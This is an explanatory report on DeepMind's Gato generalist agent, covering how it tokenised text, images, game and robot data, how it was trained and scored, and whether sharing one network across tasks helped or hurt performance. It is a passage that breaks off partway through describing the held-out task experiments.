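# DeepMind's Gato and the idea of one network for every task as a route to general AI

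## What was Gato, and why did it look like a route to general AI?

Gato was a neural network that DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented on 12 May 2022. It played Atari video games, wrote captions for photographs, held simple conversations and stacked plastic blocks with a robot arm. It did all this with a single set of about 1.2 billion weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network responds. DeepMind's announcement, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), described a network that uses context to select whether to output text, a button press or a movement of a robot's joints. In the paper of the same title, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) reported training it on 604 tasks: 596 in which it had to act in a game, a simulation or a robotics laboratory, and eight collections of text and images.

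General AI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, including work nobody prepared it for. Gato was a long way from that. On Atari, it played worse than the specialised programs it had learned from. It looked like a route to general AI because its training method came from language models, which in 2022 were getting steadily better as they grew. If the same method could handle games and robot movements, agents might improve in the same way, and most of the remaining work would be building bigger networks and gathering more data.

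### How a network learns to act

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. In Pong, the observation is the screen and the action is a push on the joystick. Today the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

Gato learned by behaviour cloning, which uses recordings of a competent player to train a network to output whatever the player did in the same situation. Its game and simulation recordings came from reinforcement learning agents, usually trained on one task or domain each, and these agents are the "experts" against which DeepMind scored it. A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy by trial and error, guided by a reward such as points in a game. It acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its weights so that actions followed by a high total become more likely. That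 total is the return, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Behaviour cloning is simpler and more stable, but it needs a competent player to copy and doesn't directly reward the network for doing better than that player.

Gato was a transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words, but in Gato they could also stand for button presses or the angles of a robot's joints. A transformer can therefore continue the record of a game by predicting the next button press, just as it continues a sentence by predicting the next word. When those predictions are sent to the game as inputs, the transformer acts as a policy, a system that chooses actions.

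Developers normally train such networks in two stages. They first pretrain a network at length on broad data, then fine-tune it more briefly on a particular task. They hope that the earlier training will improve performance on the later task, which is called positive transfer. If the earlier training makes performance worse, the transfer is negative, as it often was in game-playing agents before Gato.

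### Agents in the spring of 2022

By then, a single language model could already do many different text tasks. Reed and colleagues were inspired by two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, and cited Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) on how performance keeps improving with more parameters, data and computation. They also pointed to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that could learn hundreds of text tasks from a few examples each.

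Agents were still typically trained for a single task. In October 2021, Google's *Introducing Pathways* complained that developers trained most models from scratch to do only one thing, and compared this to forgetting how to balance before learning to jump rope. DeepMind researchers had made the same complaint about games in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), writing that "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not".

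That remark depends on the difference between reusing an architecture and reusing a set of weights, which talk of "one model for many tasks" can obscure. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, the program that made Atari a standard test in 2015, used one architecture (the same layers and the same settings) for every game. But each game got its own training run and its own weights, so fifty games required fifty networks, and nothing a network learned about bouncing balls in Pong was available to the one that played Breakout. Reed and colleagues noted that reusing an architecture in this way was much more common than using one set of weights for everything. Gato used one set of weights across domains as far apart as chat and robotics. In this report, "the single-policy approach" means training one network with one set of weights to act in every domain, with actions as the main training data from the start.

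Sharing weights lets tasks help or interfere with each other, and researchers had mostly seen interference. In *Distral*, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) reported that training on several tasks often hurt performance on each of them. They thought it likely that one task's weight updates acted as noise for the others, or that one task dominated. Raia Hadsell and Nicolas Heess, who worked on *Distral*, later worked on Gato.

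The Atari results in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) show the size of the problem most clearly. Play was scored on a scale where 0% is random button-pressing and 100% is a human player. Separate networks for each of 57 games averaged 957.6%. A single network for all 57, with just as many frames of practice per game, averaged 176.9%, and its median was 59.7%, so it fell short of the human on most games. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D worlds seen through a first-person camera, a shared network did better than separate ones, scoring 49.4% against 44.5%. Part of that gap came from extra tuning that only the shared network received, and without it the shared network scored 46.5%. The 3D tasks have the same viewpoint and physics, whereas each Atari game has its own look and rules, so a reasonable reading of the two results is that transfer depends on how much the tasks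 have in common.

Some of the trouble on Atari came from differences in how the games are scored. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the size of each weight adjustment grows with the size of the return, so a game that awards thousands of points changes the shared weights much more than a game that awards one point at a time. The usual remedy was to clip every reward to a small range, but an agent trained this way learns to collect many rewards regardless of their original size. Hessel and colleagues instead kept a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each game and trained on the rescaled value (G − μ)/σ. The single network's median score rose from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with the original, unclipped rewards. Much of the apparent conflict between skills had therefore come from the differences in scoring. Some real interference remained,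 though, and *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023), published after Gato, still listed it among the main challenges of the field.

Another way around the scoring problem is to drop the scores and copy experts. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov had tried this with eight Atari games in *Actor-Mimic* (2015). When they trained one network on all eight by ordinary reinforcement learning, it tended to do reasonably well on a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, and made little or no progress on others, such as Breakout and Pong. Then they trained a network of the same size to match the action probabilities of eight expert networks. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 however a game is scored, so no game could dominate the training. They reported that the copying network came close to its experts on seven of the eight games, although that overstates its result on Crazy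 Climber, where its average score was 59% of the expert's. On Seaquest, which the expert itself played badly, it reached 28%.

*Actor-Mimic* also tested whether this training helped with new games. It helped in Breakout, where a network that started from the copied skills scored 216 after three million frames, and one that started from random weights scored 29. The first network had already been trained on Pong, which also has a paddle and a ball. The copied skills seem to have been a handicap in Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike anything in the training, where the score after ten million frames was 23, compared with 34 from a random start. Emilio Parisotto later became a joint first author of the Gato paper, and Gato is in many respects *Actor-Mimic* on a far larger scale, with a transformer and added text and images.

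### Earlier proposals for one network

Outside games, *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) described MultiModel, a network trained on eight tasks at once, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and the parsing of English sentences. It fell well short of the best specialised systems. Compared with versions of itself trained on single tasks, it did almost as well on tasks with plenty of data and better on tasks with little. Its accuracy in image classification was 66%, down from 67%, while the share of sentences it parsed without any error rose from 11.7% to 14.5%. Surprisingly, adding image classification alone raised the parsing score to 12.7%, and the researchers conjectured that the two tasks share some basic computations. However, MultiModel was not trained to take actions, such as playing games or controlling a robot.

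*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) proposed a single network that keeps learning new skills. A copy of the network first learns a new skill by slow trial and error. The original then learns to reproduce recordings of that skill and of all its older skills worth keeping, so that it doesn't forget them. Schmidhuber expected that compressing many skills into one network would force related skills to share parts of it, and that new skills would therefore come faster. Gato resembles the second half of this scheme, because it learns by copying recordings and leaves the trial and error to outside experts.

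*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought the transformer into this line of work. It treated a recording of an agent as a sequence of states, actions and returns, and trained a transformer to predict the actions. To make the model play well, the researchers put a high desired return into the sequence and had it predict actions to match. On Atari and several other tests, this matched or beat the leading methods of its type for learning from recordings. Reed and colleagues named Decision Transformer among the closest relatives of Gato's architecture, but noted that it still had different weights for each task. Learning from recorded sequences also has a known weakness in trajectory stitching, which means combining good stretches from different recordings into a run better than any of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as Decision Transformer's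 central limitation.

Reed and colleagues cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), to support their belief that a general network would win in the end. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that methods with built-in human knowledge help at first and then stall, and that general methods overtake them as computation gets cheaper. Gato fits this argument in that a single transformer replaced hand-made designs for each domain. But Sutton trusted search and learning to scale, and he wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", whereas Gato copied what other agents had discovered. Reed and colleagues said that they could in principle have trained it by reinforcement learning as well, and that they chose plain imitation for simplicity.

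### Breadth, transfer and scale

Reed and colleagues hypothesized that one can train an agent that is generally capable on many tasks, and that this agent can then adapt to still more tasks with little extra data. They expected to achieve this by increasing the data, computation and network size while continually widening the range of tasks. They went further in closing, writing that by scaling up the same basic approach, "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". They made three claims, about breadth, transfer and scale, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true.

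Breadth is the claim that one network can do many unlike tasks. It is the easiest claim to check, since one only has to run the network on the tasks, but it is also the least informative about general AI. The larger of the two networks in *IMPALA* had 1.6 million parameters. Gato had room for more than 700 networks of that size, which is more than one for each of its 604 tasks. A network of Gato's size could therefore, in principle, be broad by storing separate skills side by side, without any skill helping with another, though nobody supposes that Gato's weights really divide up so neatly.

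General AI depends much more on transfer than on breadth, because nobody can record an expert for every task. Transfer means that training on some tasks helps with others, especially new ones. If each new skill needs as much data as the last, the network is only accumulating separate skills. The direct test is to keep a task out of training (a held-out task), fine-tune the network on a few demonstrations of it, and see whether it beats a network trained from scratch. Reed and colleagues hoped that language would provide much of the connection between tasks. A robot arm and a character in a maze are different embodiments (bodies or controls through which an agent acts) and have no actions in common, but an instruction such as "go to the red one" can apply to both.

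The claim about scale is that more parameters, data and computation will turn a network like Gato into a general agent. This claim drew the most attention, including a colleague's declaration that "the game is over", but it was the one Gato itself could do least to settle. The evidence from language models concerned text, and it was unclear whether scaling would work the same way with recordings of games and robots. DeepMind had also deliberately kept the network small, at about 1.2 billion parameters, so that it could still send the robot arm a new command 20 times a second. PaLM, announced the month before, was some 450 times as large.

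## How does one network handle text, images, games and a robot arm?

Gato's transformer was fairly ordinary. Gato was distinctive mainly in how Reed and colleagues converted each kind of data into tokens and in which tokens they trained the network to predict.

### Turning data into tokens

Text was easy to handle because language models already turn it into numbers. A standard program splits it into subwords from a fixed list of 32,000, made up of common words and fragments of rarer ones. Each subword has a number from 0 to 31,999.

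Gato splits images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered row by row from the top left. A camera image of 128 by 128 pixels makes 8 × 8 = 64 patches. Each patch takes up one place in the sequence, as a subword does. The network receives the patch's pixel values, rescaled to a small range around zero, rather than a number from a list, because there is no fixed list of patches.

An Atari joystick has at most 18 combinations of direction and button, so a single integer can represent each action. Integers for discrete choices like this range from 0 to 1,023 and overlap with the numbers used for text. Token 5 can therefore represent part of a word in one sequence and a joystick movement in another, depending only on the surrounding tokens.

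Joint angles, speeds and forces needed more work, since they can take any value and their ranges differ enormously from one machine or simulation to the next. Reed and colleagues first compressed each reading x with mu-law encoding, a formula borrowed from audio processing:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(μ|x| + 1) / ln(μM + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x. F maps a reading of 0 to 0 and a reading of 256 to 1, and DeepMind clipped anything larger to 1. The team then divided the interval from −1 to 1 into 1,024 bins of equal width and numbered them from 32,000 to 33,023, just above the numbers used for text tokens. For a joint angle of 0.5 radians, F is ln(51)/ln(25,601), or about 0.387. That falls in bin 710, counting from zero, so the angle becomes token 32,710.

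The logarithm makes the bins much finer for small readings than for large ones. A bin covers about 0.0002 units near zero and about 2 units near 100. This suits the data, because a hundredth of a radian can matter when controlling an arm, while a difference of one unit in a reading of 100 rarely does. Continuous actions went into the bins without the formula because they already lay between −1 and 1 in all of Gato's environments. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), the DeepMind paper that introduced the block-stacking test, lists a top speed of 0.07 metres per second in each direction for the robot's hand. Dividing that range into 1,024 bins gives steps of about 0.14 millimetres per second, which is probably finer than stacking requires.

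A timestep is one round of observing and acting. The observation tokens always come first, then a separator, then the action tokens. If an observation has several named parts, such as two cameras and a set of joint angles, they go in alphabetical order. That order is arbitrary, but because it never changes, the same joint always appears at the same place in the timestep. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, represented by its timesteps in chronological order.

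A transformer works on lists of numbers, so Gato converts each token into one. For text, buttons and binned readings, it looks up a learned list of 2,048 numbers in a table. For an image patch, a small image-processing network computes the 2,048 numbers from the pixels. Gato then adds learned numbers that encode the token's position in its timestep and, for a patch, its row and column in the image. The transformer's 24 layers, which hold nearly all of the 1.2 billion parameters, then process every token in the same way.

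### What the network learns to predict

At each place in a sequence, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L(θ, B) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

B is a batch of sequences, θ is the network's weights, and s_l is the token at position l in sequence b. The term p_θ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 1, the token adds nothing to the loss, and the lower the probability, the more it adds. The remaining factor, the mask m, is 1 if the token is text or part of an action and 0 otherwise.

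Because of the mask, Gato learns to predict text and actions, but not what it will observe next. Image patches and joint readings serve only as input. When a recording shows the arm releasing a block, the network learns to predict the expert's command, but the loss doesn't measure whether it can predict that the block will fall.

*A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) left out the mask and trained Gato's architecture to predict observations and rewards as well as actions. Such a network can forecast what an action would lead to, so a planning program can compare several actions before choosing one. Gato makes no such forecast and outputs what the expert would probably have done.

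Reed and colleagues didn't test whether predicting observations would have helped, but two later teams did. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built an open network similar to Gato, at about a sixth of the size. They weighted the loss on observations by κ and the loss on actions by 1 − κ, and tried various values of κ on six tasks, including Pong and two simulated robot-arm tasks. The network reached 94.5% of the expert's score when trained to predict actions alone, and 99.1% with κ at 0.005. With κ at 0.5, predicting observations interfered with learning.

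Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, also found that predicting images helped a robot-only network built on Gato's architecture. Gato's raw image patches don't come from a fixed list that a next-token prediction could choose from, so a separate network, trained beforehand, turned each image into an 8 × 8 grid of tokens that did. The main network learned to predict the image tokens five timesteps ahead, because images one step apart can look almost identical and predicting the very next one would teach it little. The mask therefore probably made Gato somewhat worse at control, although the evidence comes from one much smaller network and one that handled only robots.

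The mask also affects how much each kind of data counts in training. Nearly every token in plain text adds to the loss, but only about one in thirty does in a recording of the stacking robot, because the rest are camera patches and sensor readings.

### From a prompt to a movement

Many tasks look the same at the start. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, every task has the same format of observations and actions, so the format doesn't show whether the arm should open a drawer or press a button. To identify the task, Reed and colleagues added a prompt to the start of 25% of the training sequences, taken from another episode by the same expert on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where they often show the finished job, and half from random points. When they tested Gato on control tasks, they normally began with a successful demonstration.

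For a task in the training data, the prompt mostly serves to identify the task, and it isn't always necessary. Gallouédec and colleagues used no prompts, and their network still reached expert level on a fair number of Meta-World tasks. It learned nothing on others, such as the basketball task. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the network couldn't tell which task it was supposed to do.

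Google DeepMind (2022) described the loop through which Gato controls a game or robot. A program tokenises a demonstration and adds the first observation. Gato outputs probabilities for the next token, and the program samples one and appends it to the sequence, repeating this until the action is complete. The program then converts the action's tokens back into commands, sends them to the game or robot, and receives the next observation.

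An Atari action takes one token, but an action for the stacking robot takes five: three for the hand's speed along the three axes, one for its rotation about the vertical, and one for the gripper. Gato samples these tokens one at a time, and each depends on those before it, so the gripper command can depend on the movement just chosen. According to *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, conventional control software then works out how to turn the arm's seven joints to produce that movement. The same software keeps the hand vertical and prevents the arm from hitting the basket that holds the blocks.

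Choosing among bins has an advantage over estimating a single number when more than one action is good. Suppose experts pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A network trained to output one number with the smallest average error will aim for the middle and hit the obstacle, whereas a network that outputs probabilities can put half on each side and sample one. The form of an action also mattered for the stacking researchers' own vision-guided policy, which predates Gato. On the real robot, it succeeded in 67.9% of attempts when the gripper command was a choice between open and closed, but in only 20.7% when the command was a continuous value. In simulation, the same change lowered success by only a few points.

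### A window of seven timesteps

Gato can process 1,024 tokens at once. That is enough for several hundred words of text, but input from a robot with two cameras reaches the limit almost immediately.

Each timestep of the stacking robot takes 149 tokens. Two images of 128 by 128 pixels together make 128 of them, and seven joint angles, one gripper angle and seven numbers for the hand's position and orientation make 15. The other six are a separator and five action tokens. Gato's window of 1,024 tokens therefore holds just under seven timesteps, or about a third of a second at 20 timesteps a second. A whole episode lasts 20 seconds and would take some 60,000 tokens. Reed and colleagues reported 980 million tokens in 15,700 real-robot episodes of up to 400 timesteps, which suggests a slightly higher figure of about 156 tokens per timestep, so the window would cover slightly less time.

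This limit is less of a problem for stacking, because the cameras usually show where the blocks are now. It matters more when the right action depends on something earlier, such as a grasp that failed five seconds ago. It also keeps most of a demonstration out of the prompt, which limited what Gato could learn from one. During deployment, Reed and colleagues found it useful to carry over some of the network's internal results from before the window, a technique known as Transformer-XL memory, although they hadn't trained Gato to use it.

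Lengthening the window would have helped but required much more computation. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the window roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Gallouédec and colleagues made each timestep shorter instead. Their network compresses an entire observation into one list of numbers and an entire action into another, so a timestep always takes two places in the sequence. By their count, this gave them a window 19 times as long as Gato's on Atari, measured in timesteps, and more than 25 times as long on Meta-World. But a whole screen has to fit into 768 numbers, while Gato had 2,048 for every patch. Bousmalis and colleagues accepted an even shorter memory. They kept the 1,024 tokens but repeated a picture of the finished task at every timestep, which left room for only about three timesteps.

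### The recordings and their experts

The 596 control tasks made up 85.3% of the training mix. The other 14.7% was text and images, including web pages, books, code, captioned pictures, and questions about pictures.

The reinforcement learning agents that Gato copied were among the best available for their tasks, but DeepMind recorded them while they were still learning, so the raw data included a lot of clumsy early play. Reed and colleagues found that it helped to keep only the episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's return, defined as the agent's highest average return over a run of consecutive episodes. They used an average so that one lucky game wouldn't raise the threshold too far.

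The recordings for BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, came from a hand-written bot rather than a learned agent. Gallouédec and colleagues, who also used the bot, noted that it has access to the full state of the grid, while the network trained to copy it receives only part. The network can't always match the bot, because some of the bot's moves depend on information the network doesn't have.

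*Beyond Pick-and-Place* describes the longer process that produced the stacking robot's expert. The researchers first trained an agent in simulation by reinforcement learning, giving it the exact position of every block. A policy on the real robot doesn't have those positions, so they trained another network to choose the same actions from camera images. Gato then learned from recordings of the camera-based network.

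That project also measured how much skill can be lost in copying. On five sets of test blocks in simulation, the agent that knew the blocks' positions succeeded 79.3% of the time. A camera-based network trained to copy recordings of this agent, as in behaviour cloning, succeeded 52.4% of the time. The researchers raised this to 74.2% by letting the learner control the arm while the agent supplied the right action for each situation the learner got into. Recordings alone work less well because the learner's small errors lead it into situations the agent never encountered, so the recordings don't show what to do there.

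This problem also applies to Gato, because it learned entirely from recordings. Keeping only the high-scoring episodes may have made it worse, since an expert that rarely gets into trouble provides few examples of recovering. On the other hand, Gato copied a teacher that worked from the same cameras, which removes one source of difficulty. It is hard to say how these effects balance out, because DeepMind didn't train a version of Gato interactively.

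### The training run

DeepMind trained Gato in about four days on 256 TPU v3 chips, Google's processors for machine learning. The run had one million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 520 billion tokens.

By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, compute the prediction, and about four work out how to change the weights. With Gato's exact size of 1.18 billion parameters and 5.2 × 10¹¹ training tokens, the total is 6 × 1.18 × 10⁹ × 5.2 × 10¹¹, or about 3.7 × 10²¹ operations. The hardware figures fit this estimate, since the 256 chips could have done roughly 1.1 × 10²² operations in four days at full speed, and training runs commonly achieve a third to a half of the theoretical maximum. Gato's training used little computation even by the standards of 2022. PaLM,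 which Google trained on 780 billion tokens, needed nearly 700 times as many operations by the same rule.

DeepMind didn't sample the recordings in proportion to their size. The table shows some of the control domains. The last column is an estimate of how many times training went through each domain's data, calculated as the domain's share times 520 billion, divided by its number of recorded tokens.

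| Domain | Tasks | Tokens recorded | Share of training mix | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (3D worlds) | 254 | 194 billion | 9.35% | 0.25 |
| Atari (main set) | 51 | 1.26 billion | 9.5% | 40 |
| BabyAI | 46 | 22.8 billion | 9.06% | 2 |
| Meta-World | 45 | 3.39 billion | 8.96% | 14 |
| Simulated bodies with large random changes | 26 | 791 billion | 3.04% | 0.02 |
| Stacking, real robot | 1 | 0.98 billion | 1.33% | 7 |

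Sampling each dataset in proportion to its size would have given about half of the training to a single family of simulated bodies and less than a thousandth to Atari. The weighting prevented this, but Gato still went through its main Atari recordings about 40 times and saw only a fiftieth of the recordings of the simulated bodies. More than half of the 1.5 trillion tokens of control data that Reed and colleagues reported came from the 26 tasks using those bodies, so the total overstates the data's variety.

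Text and images together came to about 77 billion tokens, of which about 35 billion were plain text. Because of the mask, text probably made up a much larger share of what Gato had to predict than of the training mix. The amount of text was still small for a language model, since GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Why the robot kept the network small

At 20 commands a second, Gato has 50 milliseconds for each. In that time it has to process about 150 new tokens and then sample five action tokens one at a time, each requiring another pass through the whole network.

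At two bytes per weight, 1.2 billion weights take up 2.4 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of them from memory on every pass. A high-end desktop graphics card of the period could read about 900 gigabytes a second, so one pass takes at least 2.7 milliseconds, and five take at least 13. For a network ten times as large, the five passes alone would take roughly 130 milliseconds or more, well over the limit. Reed and colleagues expected the feasible size to grow as hardware and network designs improved.

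Users can wait a second for a chatbot's reply or two for a caption, but a robot arm needs faster responses. Because Gato uses one set of weights for every task, the robot's deadline limited the size of the whole network. DeepMind could have trained a much larger Gato for text and games alone, but it would have had to drop the robot or give it a separate network.

The limit depended heavily on how the robot receives its commands. In 2023 Google DeepMind built a 55-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, which was pretrained on text and images and then trained further to output robot actions. *RT-2* (2023) reports that the model was too large for any computer on or beside the robot, so the researchers ran it in a data centre and sent it requests over the network. They accepted slower control in return for a larger model. The 55-billion-parameter model produced between one and three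 commands a second, while a version with 5 billion parameters produced about five.

Later systems avoid part of that trade-off by predicting a chunk of several actions at once. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) describes two ways to run them. If the robot waits for each chunk before moving, a late result makes it stall or repeat old commands. Many deployed systems therefore compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to wait, but it then acts on older observations and may be less accurate. Faster software also helps. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) describes restructuring the computations so that a robot model with billions of parameters could keep up with a camera at 30 frames a second, where such models usually need hundreds of milliseconds per pass. In the paper's demonstration, the robot caught a falling pen every time.

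By November 2026, a model controlling a real robot could be hundreds of times larger than in Gato's day. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports a 552-billion-parameter model that controlled a real robot as it plugged in a charger, with a median delay of 384 milliseconds per chunk of commands. In a simulated test, it took only 1.9 times as long as a 2-billion-parameter model, despite having 276 times as many parameters. This is partly because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, processes the camera images just once per chunk, and runs on four data-centre processors. But 384 milliseconds is nearly eight timesteps of Gato's robot, so a model like this can't choose every command from the latest image, as Gato did.

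## How well did Gato perform, and did learning one task help with another?

Reed and colleagues tested Gato mainly on tasks from its own training set. They ran it 50 times on each simulated task and converted its average score into a percentage of the expert's:

percentage = 100 × (Gato's score − random score) / (expert's score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that an agent that picks actions at random gets 0% and the expert gets 100%. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the expert earns 5,200, an average of 2,700 points puts Gato at 50%. This lets readers compare a game worth thousands of points with a robot task that has a small fixed reward, but 50% doesn't mean the same thing in every task. In a balancing task, it could mean that the pole falls halfway through every attempt, or that it stays up in half of them.

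Gato scored above 50% of the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. Eight of the 604 are collections of text and images with no expert score, so Gato passed that mark on about three quarters of the 596 tasks in which it had to act.

### Scores on familiar tasks

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's results |
|---|---|---|
| Atari (main set) | 51 | Average human score or better on 23 games, more than twice the human score on 11 |
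| BabyAI | 46 | Over 80% of the expert's score on nearly all levels |
| Meta-World | 45 | Over 50% on 44 tasks, over 80% on 35, over 90% on 3 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies, from joint readings) | 30 | Over 50% on 21 tasks, over 80% on 18 |

On Meta-World, Gato usually came close to the expert without matching it. Its DM Control results were more divided. It did well on 18 tasks, scored 50% or less on nine, and fell in between on only three. The Atari row compares Gato with an average human player, who is easier to match than the expert on most games.

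Gato scored 75% on BossLevel, which Reed and colleagues called the most difficult BabyAI task. Two earlier systems had scored 77% and 90% after training on that level alone with a million demonstrations, whereas Gato could also do hundreds of other tasks. In *Gato's Generalisation*, a sceptical reading of the paper, Oliver Sourbut pointed out that, according to a footnote in the paper, Gato did worse on some other levels than on this "most difficult" one.

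The total of 450 depends heavily on DeepMind Lab, whose 254 tasks make up more than two fifths of the control tasks. Most of the tasks on which Gato fully matched its expert were 3D ones like these. However, the DeepMind Lab expert was a single agent that had trained on only 18 tasks. DeepMind then recorded it on all the others without further training. For most of these tasks, a score of 100% means matching an agent that was new to the task. A high percentage there is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same percentage on Atari, where each expert had practised its game at length.

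### Stacking, captions and conversation

DeepMind tested Gato on a real robot with a test called Skill Generalization. The robot has to put a red block on a blue one while a green block gets in the way, and the test uses five sets of shapes that don't appear in training. Some sets are awkward to stack, and in one the robot may have to tip the blue block over with the red one first.

Gato succeeded in 50.2% of 1,000 stacking attempts. A network from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* that had learned only stacking, by copying successful recordings, succeeded in 49%. With 1,000 attempts, a difference of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The networks differed most on the third set of shapes, where Gato succeeded in 50.5% of attempts and the stacking network in 39.3%.

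This was a good result for a network that also played Atari, but the stacking network it was compared with was only moderately good. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* reports that the training recordings came from an early agent that managed only 32.6% on the test shapes, because collecting data with so many different blocks took too long to repeat with a better agent. A method that also learned which recorded actions had worked out well reached 55.6% from the same data. A hand-written program reached 51.2%, although its programmers had tuned it on the test shapes.

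In Skill Mastery, the test with familiar shapes, an earlier version of Gato that had trained on the five test sets succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, compared with 74.6% for the matching stacking network. If the change of version made little difference, Gato kept about two thirds of its success rate on new shapes.

Reed and colleagues gave samples of Gato's captions and conversations instead of scores, and called both abilities rudimentary. They printed the first three captions it produced for each of several photographs. All three captions for one photograph describe a man holding something up, but the object is a plate of food in one, a banana in another and a slice of cake in the third. All three captions for a photograph of children at a table correctly mention pizza. Reed and colleagues hand-picked the conversations but still described the replies as often superficial or factually wrong.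 They expected a larger network to do better, which was plausible given how little text Gato had trained on.

### The same network trained only on Atari

DeepMind also trained Gato's 1.18-billion-parameter design on Atari alone. The generalist beat the average human on 23 of the 51 games, while this specialist did so on 44. On the other seven, the experts whose recorded play the specialist learned from had scored below the human average. The specialist therefore beat the average human on every game for which its recordings contained better-than-human play. The design and recordings were good enough for Atari, and something about learning the other tasks at the same time made Gato worse at it.

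Reed and colleagues attributed the gap to limited capacity. The generalist had the same number of weights as the specialist but much more to learn, so they took the result as a sign that a bigger Gato would do better.

The alternative is that the tasks interfered with each other, as in *IMPALA* and *Distral*, which can happen even when a network has enough capacity. It seems unlikely that Gato was simply too small. Sourbut noted that it was about a thousand times the size of a Deep Q-Network that could play one game. Those networks played worse than Gato's experts, and a transformer probably stores skills less compactly, but the difference in size is very large.

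The Meta-World results also count somewhat against limited capacity as an explanation. Reed and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter version of Gato's design on all 50 Meta-World tasks, and it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average, without the extra information about the simulation's physical state that Gato received. Gato was 15 times as large but passed 90% of the expert's score on only three of its 45 Meta-World tasks. The first figure is a success rate and the second is based on a share of the expert's reward, and the experts differed too, but a model evidently doesn't need a billion parameters to do well on Meta-World.

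A third possibility is that Gato trained less on Atari. Its main Atari recordings made up 9.5% of its training mix, whereas the specialist trained on nothing else. This seems less likely to explain most of the gap, since Gato still went through those recordings about 40 times.

Training a smaller Atari specialist, with about 110 million parameters (9.5% of Gato's), would help show whether limited capacity or interference between tasks explains Gato's lower Atari score. If the specialist also beat the human on only about 23 games, capacity would be a good explanation. If it still beat the human on about 44, Gato had enough capacity for Atari and the other tasks must have interfered. Both networks would need the same amount of Atari training for a fair comparison. Training a bigger generalist wouldn't separate the two explanations. More weights add capacity but also make it easier for different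 tasks to use different weights, so an improvement would fit either explanation.

Researchers have since made this kind of comparison for text, images and speech. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) defines competition between two types of data as doing worse than two separate models that each train on the same number of tokens of their own type. If the shared model does better, the types are in synergy. In simplified form, the difference in loss between shared and separate training is

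ΔL = A/N^α + B/D^β − C

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. The first two terms represent competition and shrink as the model and the data grow. C represents synergy and stays fixed. The two types of data stop competing when ΔL reaches zero, which the paper calls the competition barrier.

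If this formula applied to Gato, a large enough version would gain from learning everything together, but the formula partly assumes that outcome. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the barrier exists because the formula treats synergy as a constant, C. If C is positive, it will eventually exceed the other two terms, which keep shrinking. Nobody fitted such a formula to Gato's games and robots, so it is unknown how large C is for Atari and text, or even whether it is positive.

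DeepMind's Atari comparison changed the data mixture, the amount of Atari training and the number of repetitions all at once, so it is good evidence that the generalist did worse on Atari but poor evidence about why. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) describes a more careful design, which varies the model's capacity and uses separate training runs to measure the effects of scale, repeated data, transfer between pairs of data types, and interference among three types. It also allows effects between data types to differ by direction, so text could harm Atari performance without Atari data harming text performance.

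### Four held-out tasks

Even if Gato performed worse on each familiar task, broad training could still be worthwhile if it made new tasks easier to learn. Reed and colleagues tested whether it did by keeping four tasks out of training. In the cart-pole task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. In the Meta-World assembly task, a simulated arm fits a ring-shaped part over a peg. In the DeepMind Lab task, the player collects apples in a 3D world. The Atari task is Boxing.

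DeepMind wanted Gato to learn new tasks from demonstrations in its prompt, as a language model learns from a few written examples. But Gato's context window was too short, and prompting with demonstrations brought no significant gain. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned the network on a limited number of demonstrations of one task at a time. This produced a separate modified copy for each new task, so Gato was no longer a single set of weights for everything.

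The experiment compared four starting points, each followed by the same fine-tuning:

- pretraining on all of Gato's data, apart from the held-out tasks
- pretraining only on data from the new task's own domain, such as other Atari games for Boxing
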